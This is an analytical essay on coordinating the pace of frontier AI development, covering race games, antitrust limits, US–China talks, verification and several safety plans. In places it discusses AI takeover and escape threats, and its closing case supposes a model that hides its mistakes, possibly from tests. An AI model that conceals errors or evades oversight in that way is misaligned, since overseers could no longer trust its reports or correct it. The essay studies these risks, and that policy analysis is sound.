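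A company with a lead can wait without anyone else's agreement. But it has to get ahead first, usually by developing AI quickly, and its extra time runs out when the next company catches up. An agreement can provide more time than any company has alone, since two developers three months apart could both wait a year. However, each has to trust the other to keep waiting, and a company that secretly breaks the agreement may gain a bigger advantage than it could have won in an open race.

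### One table, two games

In this example, two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| Your payoff | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gets you 5 instead of 4 if the other developer slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if it races, so you do better by racing either way. The same is true for the other developer, so you both race and get 2, although you would both have preferred 4. Promising each other to slow down doesn't help, because each of you would gain by breaking the promise.

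If racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because a rushed system is more likely to cause a disaster, this is an assurance game, or stag hunt. A developer still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does best to slow down if its rival slows down, so neither has a reason to break an agreement it expects the other to keep. With these payoffs, slowing down is the better choice for a developer that is more than two-thirds confident its rival will do the same.

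Good information about the other side may be enough to get both sides to slow down in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 point for racing would turn this prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a fine of more than 2 points would make slowing down the best choice whatever the other developer did.

It is hard to tell which game the real companies are in. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that no company wants to slow down first, even if all agree that a slowdown would be safer. That is true in both games, since slowing down alone is the worst outcome in each. Several chief executives have publicly supported slower progress, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a joint slowdown is better than a race in both games. A company's behavior when it was sure that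 its rivals were waiting would be better evidence, but no company has yet been in that position.

### Whether a country should want to win

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI isn't in a country's own interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. People who favour racing believe AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate every other country. The paper represents this view as a prisoner's dilemma and then changes three of the payoffs.

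| Outcome for your country | The case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | With cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only you race | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One objection to racing is that it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including misaligned AI, a preventive war by a country that fears losing, and the misuse of AGI by whoever controls it. Alignment research would directly address only misalignment. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if the country can't risk stopping. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI.

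Leading may also be worth less than it seems. Each generation of AI might be only slightly more powerful than the last, so the leader might have to be many generations ahead to dominate anyone. Before it got that far, a rival could steal its models or attack its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that joint restraint is also worth more, because countries that cooperate could develop safety techniques together and would be less likely to fight. The result is an assurance game, in which each country does best to show restraint if it expects the others to do the same.

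They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. But even the order shows how much depends on the last change. After the first two changes, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if it doesn't. A government that thinks cooperation is hopeless could therefore accept most of the argument and still race.

The most serious reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that a rival may race anyway. Most of the danger would then exist whatever a country did, and joining the race would add a little to it but make the rival less likely to dominate that country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They argue that nobody can be certain of this, since a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Writing in 2025, they also denied that a race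 to AGI was under way, noting that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems.

Trump's refusal to slow down has since made that denial harder to defend. But the reply depends on the claim that China would race no matter what the United States did, and Trump's refusal is not evidence for that.

Countries could also deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage any project that went too far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, a country might have to threaten missile strikes on data centres.

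In 2024, Amodei supported an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would get clearly ahead in AI and then bargain with other countries from a position of strength. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected that a lead is worthless to a coalition that can't control what it builds. He called the contest a suicide race, which everyone loses if anyone finishes. He argued that the United States and China should each impose safety standards on their own companies, since neither government wants to lose control to a machine.

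If both governments believed that neither side could control AGI, they wouldn't need much of an agreement, because each would hold back for its own sake. Tegmark's critique is less persuasive to a government that thinks its own side could control AGI and the other side could not. That government would still want the lead, and better evidence about whether anyone can control such systems might do more to change its mind than a treaty would.

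### When the more careful company should step aside

Companies can also agree on which of them should deploy. In Lifland and Siegmann's plan, leading companies would choose whichever system turns out to be the most aligned. Magma would also help other cautious developers with alignment and might use its test results to persuade governments to regulate.

In their example, the careful firm has a 10% chance of building an aligned system and its competitor has a 4% chance. A plan for one company can't make use of the competitor's 4% chance, because that company can only deploy its own system or wait.

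To see what the second firm adds, suppose the first firm has a test that 90% of aligned systems and 20% of misaligned ones would pass. These two figures are invented. Out of 1,000 systems that the first firm might build, the results would be:

| | Aligned | Misaligned | Total | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 180 | 270 | 33% |
| Fail | 10 | 720 | 730 | 1.4% |

The first firm's system fails 73% of the time, and a system that has failed has only a 1.4% chance of being aligned. The second firm's system, at 4%, is then more likely to be aligned. If the first firm deploys when its system passes and lets the second firm deploy when it fails, about 29 of the 730 failures in every 1,000 cases become successes, instead of 10. This raises the overall chance of success from 10% to 11.9%.

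This calculation assumes that exactly one of the two systems will be deployed, that the second firm has a comparable system ready, and that the first firm reports its result honestly. It also assumes that the first firm's failure is not evidence about the second firm's system. If both firms had used the same training method, the failure would lower the second firm's chance too, but stepping aside would still help as long as that chance remained above 1.4%.

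Even then, the second firm's system has a 96% chance of being misaligned, so it could be far more valuable for both firms to agree not to deploy yet. If the first firm could keep starting again until a system passed the test, with a fresh 10% chance of alignment each time, the system it deployed would have a 33% chance of being aligned. The true chance would probably be lower, because a firm that repeatedly builds systems to pass the same test may get better at passing it without getting better at alignment. The process would take almost four attempts on average, and no deal about who deploys could make up for the lost time.

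A firm would find it hard to step aside after spending billions of dollars on a system. Lifland and Siegmann expected prestige to make deployment difficult to resist, and suggested giving more prestige to companies that hold back. Companies might also have to agree to share the profits. Otherwise, the first firm would have a strong reason to misreport a failed test.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for pacing AI development. The first step, admitting embedded evaluators, is the only one a company can take by itself. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the steps did not have to happen strictly in order.

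*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what the second step might involve. Developers could agree on checkpoints, such as requiring a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate to pass particular alignment tests before they go further. They could also limit the computing power they use in training, the kinds of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI.

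The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's third step would start with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later. He thought a complete global pause was unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

Amodei runs a company much like Magma, and his plan concedes a good deal to critics of the single-developer framing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wrote in his second essay that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. But he still wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so although he rejects relying on one careful company, he relies in a similar way on one group of countries.

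Companies can also help one another slow down by revealing how fast they are progressing. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text. METR used them to calculate that pretraining loss, which falls as the predictions improve, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Outsiders could not have made that comparison from product launches. The figures are an imperfect measure of progress, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and because much of what makes a model dangerous may come from later training. OpenAI can also stop publishing them at any time.

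### The trouble with competition law

American competition law may forbid the agreements that would slow AI most effectively. The Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal without examining their effects. For other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to pace AI development as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

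Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Amodei's September essay asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The Associated Press reported that six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

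The subscribers may have a weak case, because supporting a proposal in public is different from agreeing to carry it out. The lawsuit could still discourage cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had argued that the possibility of legal action might deter companies even if their fears were unfounded. Felstead wanted the government to say which kinds of collaboration were legally safe. The candidates included testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold.

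Only the last of these directly slows anyone down, and it also looks the most like a restriction on output. Lifland and Siegmann's pact has the same problem, since a court might see it as an agreement to keep one competitor's product off the market.

The companies disagree about how much antitrust law is holding them back. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for shared testing and accident reports. It would offer less protection for a joint slowdown, because private customers can sue even if the government does not.

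### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

The United States and China took a small step towards coordination during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the agreement from the Chinese side. According to *Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, neither government had explained what would count as an incident or which agency would use the channel.

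A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it wouldn't limit what either country builds. If American AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese networks, officials in Beijing might mistake the breach for a deliberate attack unless somebody in Washington could quickly tell them otherwise. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his second essay.

China was much less receptive to Amodei's own plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a Chinese description of it as a "Cold War playbook", and an article in the state-run Global Times that called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy. But China did not reject coordination altogether. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Xi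 told Trump the two countries could cooperate more on AI, and said the technology must stay under human control.

Other countries have tried to coordinate without waiting for the United States and China. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

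Nobody in 2026 created anything like IAIA, the monitoring agency in Karnofsky's scenario. That year's agreements mostly covered communication, testing and warnings, and none required a country or company to slow down. A company like Magma could reasonably expect better communication with its rivals, but it could not count on them to slow down.

### Checking that the other side is waiting

Sceptics reply that a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. Countries faced this problem in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors were necessary because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. That year's treaty left out underground tests, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts.

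A rate of self-improvement is even harder to detect than an underground explosion. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Agreeing on what to measure is also hard. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he preferred pacing to a pause.

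Monitoring computing power is more practical. Data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide, and an agreement could require operators to hand over usage records. Specialized chips might one day prove how people had used them without revealing anything else. But War on the Rocks points out that each extra check may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. Better algorithms could also allow a country to train dangerous systems in smaller, less visible data centres.

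These are good reasons to expect verification to be imperfect, but it can still be enough in an assurance game. In the version above, slowing down is the better choice if you are more than two-thirds confident that the other developer will slow down too. Suppose you are 50% confident and have an inspection method that detects 60% of developers who are secretly racing and never flags an honest one. If the inspection finds nothing, your confidence rises to 71%, which is enough to make slowing down the better choice.

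In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone would not prevent a race, because each developer would want to race even if it were certain that the other was waiting. Inspections would have to come with penalties, and the penalties would have to be larger if some cheating went undetected. The fine needed to turn the dilemma into an assurance game rises from 1 point to about 1.7 when the chance of detection falls from 100% to 60%.

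Two American companies could use the same evaluators and sue each other in the same courts, but the United States and China have no such arrangement. In Shapira's podcast *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the security analysts Jeremie and Edouard Harris predicted that the two countries would not sign a treaty under present conditions, partly because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect the presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills people, and they say the technology to check that China had stopped does not exist yet. If they are right, people should develop that technology before the disaster, because leaders won't have time to wait for it afterward.

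### Whether a lead helps in negotiations

Defenders of staying ahead argue that a lead helps secure agreements, because the side in front has more to bargain with. Amodei thinks that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits with China. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favour a longer lead, for the leverage and the extra time to manage risks. A large lead makes it safer to offer a slowdown, because if China cheated, the United States could lose some of its lead and still be ahead.

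But the leading country may also have less interest in a deal. War on the Rocks suggests that both sides are most likely to accept monitoring when neither can be sure that a lead will last. A country that expects a lasting advantage would lose some of it by revealing what it was doing. Trump, for example, said in September that he would rather not work more closely with China on AI because the United States was so far ahead.

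The effect on the country behind is uncertain too. The New Indian Express describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modeled a two-player race mathematically. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, this ends when the player behind becomes more worried about a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. If the model is right, sharing evidence about dangerous AI with China could do more to bring about an agreement than tighter export controls, although the controls might still gain time.

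Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Building up a lead over several years would be a slow way to prepare for that. His narrow deals could come sooner, and they don't obviously require a larger lead than the United States already has.

Magma could face the same choice with its own competitors. A company well ahead of its rivals has enough of a lead to offer a joint delay, but they may suspect that it wants to preserve its position. An offer from a company level with its rivals, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in late 2026, is easier to believe because both sides would give up about as much.

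### Who profits from a slowdown

Joint limits could also protect the companies already in the lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would burden newcomers with rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposed legislation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thought the leading companies would write the rules and keep others out.

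Diario TI reports that Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at the frontier, which would spare most small ones. But the rules would apply to a newcomer once it caught up, just as it began to threaten the leaders. Customers might then pay more for weaker products.

In the table of payoffs, profits from reduced competition would raise the value of slowing down together and so make the agreement more stable. Companies might keep it out of self-interest even if they stopped caring about safety. But the table leaves out customers and would-be competitors, who would be harmed. Whether that harm is justified depends on how much the slowdown reduces the risk. A pact that raised prices but left training runs unchanged would do no more for safety than an ordinary cartel.

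The design of the limit also matters. If developers agreed to freeze everyone's computing power at its present level, the largest company would stay the largest. Amodei prefers safety thresholds, which would in principle let a newcomer with better safeguards overtake an established company. He has not proposed specific thresholds, and if the leading companies set them, they could choose ones they already met.

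## Other ways to frame the problem

A planner can address many of the objections by modifying the Magma scenario, for instance by shortening the company's lead or adding employees who resist a decision, and then checking which advice changes. But even a corrected scenario only helps work out what one company should do. An official deciding whether to block a model and a safety researcher whose managers won't listen face different questions. They may do better to start from how much political will there is to reduce the risk, from the choices governments make, or from a game in which many players act at once. Each of these starting points also relies on idealizations.

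### Plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five plans for preventing misaligned AI from taking over. Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted them by how much support there is for addressing this risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety work |
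|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | 10 years |
| B | The American government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. After considering how likely and how dangerous each situation was, he thought most effort should go into Plans C and D.

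Magma is a version of Plan C with more time. Karnofsky gave Magma 6 to 24 months, while Greenblatt gave the leading company at most nine months and expected more than a year only if the US government helped secure it.

Plan D, which has no counterpart in Karnofsky's scenario, is for safety staff who have failed to persuade their company's leaders and have to decide what to do with the little computing power they control. Greenblatt can therefore represent a split within a company, which Karnofsky can't do while he treats Magma as one decision-maker.

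All five plans involve the same danger and someone trying to reduce it, but they differ in how much support there is and therefore how much time is available. Their main simplification is to treat support as a single scale. In June 2026 the American government was willing to block two of Anthropic's models over hacking, but three months later the president refused to slow AI development. The government had the power that Plan B requires but was using it for a different purpose.

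Greenblatt has since revised Plan C with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed AI scenarios. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises their notes, in which the leading company is 1 to 12 months ahead. Recent leads of about seven weeks are within this range but below the earlier minimum of two months. The company's leaders are also less ideal than Magma's. They will slow down for several months if necessary, but they lean towards proceeding and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their plan.

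Greenblatt and Larsen also consider an option they call "self-immolation". The leading company would stop making its AI more capable, let its rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that whichever company ended up ahead could use. Giving up the lead would show governments and competitors that the company was serious. One objection is that the rivals might not use the research, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this is convenient for a company to believe. They expect chief executives to refuse anyway.

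### The same idealization, moved to Washington

In July 2026, Greenblatt and Larsen also published a scenario about Plan A with four co-authors. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down and let each other check that they have. Superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human experts, arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

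Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario by assumption, while other countries have to follow their incentives. Karnofsky made a similar assumption about Magma, with a similar defence and drawback. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz describes AI researcher Richard Ngo's complaint that readers can't easily tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are there for realism.

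Assuming a wise government is particularly risky for a plan that has to last more than a decade. To discourage cheating, the two countries would keep the means to destroy each other's new data centres if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this works only while both governments believe a rapid takeoff would be too dangerous, and a new president may not believe that. Alexander makes a related point about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. One reader of the announcement pointed out that the plan also omits the possibility that the American government might take over the AI companies.

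The scenario's authors gave Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Whether to work towards it anyway depends partly on how much better it is than the alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates by Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, who had extended Karnofsky's scenario in 2022. Lifland put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72% under Plan A, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D, which in this version means racing at nearly full speed.

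By these figures, making Plan A one percentage point more likely at the expense of Plan D would cut the overall risk by 0.47 points. Doing the same for Plan C would cut it by 0.15 points. Work on Plan A is therefore the better use of effort unless Plan A is more than about three times as hard to bring about as Plan C. But Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, and the authors disagree widely about Plan C. According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 20%, while Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at about 70%. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt has much more reason to help prepare one careful company than someone who agrees with Larsen and Kokotajlo.

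### Four ways governments might respond

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), frame the problem around governments. They think that if developers build superintelligence soon, they will by default lose control of it. Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios and rate the risks of each, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent dictatorship.

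| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The American government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
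| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another down by threatening to interfere | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher consider the same dangers under different government responses. A careful company matters less in their scenarios than in Karnofsky's. If governments regulate lightly, it is one of several companies racing, and if there is a national project, the government is in charge.

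They favour the halt, which might have to last for decades. They admit it would be hard to bring about and isn't a complete strategy. But they list that difficulty separately from the risk ratings, so anyone who looks only at the ratings will learn how safe a halt would be but not how likely it is. The scenarios also mostly treat each country as a single actor, the habit Allison criticized.

For the threat of sabotage to work, security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but poor enough for rival governments to see what was happening and interfere. Karnofsky, by contrast, wants Magma's security to be as tight as possible.

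Barnett and Scher predicted in May 2025 that a light-touch world wouldn't last, because governments would get more involved as AI became important to their armies and economies. Thirteen months later, the American government restricted the newest models of both leading companies. That supports their prediction, but the result doesn't fully match any of the four scenarios, because companies still run development while the government sometimes decides who may use what they build.

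*We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Barnett and Scher's plan the broadest anyone has published and argues for more plans that cover several possible futures. Because the plan is so broad, it is less detailed. It offers about 400 research questions, such as how governments could monitor computing power during a halt, but relatively little that a company could act on immediately. Its most widely useful recommendation is to build the "off switch" before anyone agrees to use it, since even people who doubt that AI will be misaligned might want governments to be able to stop a project that was helping terrorists.

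### Games with many players

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of transformative AI. Players represent either governments, including those of the United States and China, or developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game the following year. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes lessons from its first 30 events and says the game was meant partly for people who work, or want to work, on AI policy.

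*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 further games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

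In a role-playing game, the roles and rules are fixed but the players' decisions vary. This removes one of the main simplifications in the Magma scenario, because rivals and governments can respond in ways that Magma's planner didn't expect. For example, a player who announces a delay learns within the hour whether any other player will delay too.

In a tabletop game, a few people stand in for a whole government or company, and they can't reproduce its routines or the thousands of employees who might walk out. The designers also have to decide in advance how quickly AI improves and how much safety work helps, so if their rules make racing dangerous, races will end badly however the players behave.

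These games prove very little about the real world. The 2025 study had no control group and relies on the observations of three lead facilitators who had helped develop the game, although an independent party did conduct structured interviews with them. If about half of the 43 games had ended in an agreement, sampling error alone would leave the game's true rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%, and even a precise rate would describe the game rather than how Washington or Beijing would behave. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* cites the good record of role-play as a forecasting method in other fields, but nobody can yet compare these games with the actual arrival of transformative AI.

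A game can reveal possibilities that planners hadn't considered. If one player steals another's model during a safety delay, even once, a planner who hadn't thought of theft learns that it could happen.

### What each framing covers

| Framing | Unity | Motives | Money | Rivals | States | Usable advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | One decision-maker | Good by assumption | Mostly left out | At least six months behind | Helpers | Detailed, for one company |
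| Greenblatt's plans | Leaders and safety staff can differ | Vary with the plan | Limits safety work | Determine the time available | Absent, in charge or cooperating | For companies, safety teams and governments |
| MIRI's scenarios | Countries mostly act as units | Vary; officials may seize power | Drives companies to race | Mainly other countries | Central | Mainly for governments and researchers |
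| Intelligence Rising | Separate players | Up to each player | Depends on the rules | Respond to each move | Players | Practice, not a plan |

The objections about governments and agreements support a different framing. Magma can lobby for a treaty, but someone who wants to know which treaty to sign, or what to do if it collapses, has to consider different ways states might behave. Barnett and Scher do this directly, and Greenblatt does it in Plans A and B.

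Other objections can be met with a correction and don't require a new framing. Under any framing, a company that wants to know how long it could afford to wait needs to forecast its revenue and expenses. An outsider who doubts a company's motives needs evidence about that company. Replacing Magma with a well-meaning government would raise the same doubt about the government.

The Magma framing only partly covers disagreement among employees. Adding dissenters to Magma helps its leaders see what might go wrong with their plan, but the dissenters will find more advice in Greenblatt's Plan D.

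Karnofsky didn't expect Magma to do all of this work. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, careful AI projects are only one part of his approach, and he acknowledged that his readers often assumed such projects did more harm than good.

### Delaying a release by three months

Suppose a company has finished a powerful new model, and tests show that it sometimes hides its mistakes. The managers are considering a three-month delay to fix the problem.

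This is an easy decision for Magma. It has at least six months before a rival can deploy anything comparable, so it should wait, work on the flaw, and share what it learns with IAIA and careful competitors.

In Greenblatt's Plan C, three months could be a third of the company's lead or longer than the whole lead. Greenblatt and Larsen advise saving most of the lead until AI systems are good enough to automate AI research, because those systems could do far more safety work in each month of waiting. This is a reason not to delay an earlier model for long. However, their advice is about pauses in making AI more capable, and a company that delays a model's release can keep training the next one. That would use up less of its lead but would do nothing about the danger from models running inside the company.

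Under Plan D, the safety team can't order a delay, but it might ask for two more weeks of testing and enough computing power to study the flaw. Under Plans A and B, the team's managers could ask a government to make rivals wait too.

Barnett and Scher's scenarios shift the focus to who has the authority to decide. Under a halt, the company couldn't release the model until regulators were satisfied, which might take far longer than three months. In a national project, officials would decide, probably taking China into account. Under light-touch regulation, the company could wait on its own, but other companies would keep racing. Where countries threaten one another with sabotage, an unexplained delay might look like a secret military project, so it would be safer to let other governments see what the company was doing.

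A company deciding whether to delay a release could play out the next six months as a game several times, with and without the delay. The game wouldn't settle the choice, but it could reveal responses the company hadn't planned for, such as a rival bringing its own launch forward or a government demanding the unreleased model for its intelligence agencies.

All four approaches support much the same precautions. The company should protect the model from theft while it waits, since a stolen copy could cancel the benefit of the delay. The sabotage scenario is the only partial exception, because security that kept out every foreign government could be destabilizing. The company should also find out what its rivals are doing, because the downside of waiting depends on them in every case. It should assign people to the flaw before the delay begins, since three months in which nobody works on it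 would only postpone the problem.

The approaches differ on whether the company should wait if nobody else does. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China as well. If he is right, a late release would shorten an American company's lead over Chinese developers by less than three months, because they would have to wait longer for a model to learn from. This would not help the company against its American rivals.

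Kokotajlo also thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AI, partly because a misaligned system might hide its aims. He expects several stops on the way to superintelligence, some long enough to restart training with a different design. The three-month delay therefore makes most sense if the company can test whether its fix removed the flaw. If the managers suspect that the model has also learned to hide its mistakes from the tests, they will probably need more time than their lead allows, and would have to get it from their competitors or government.
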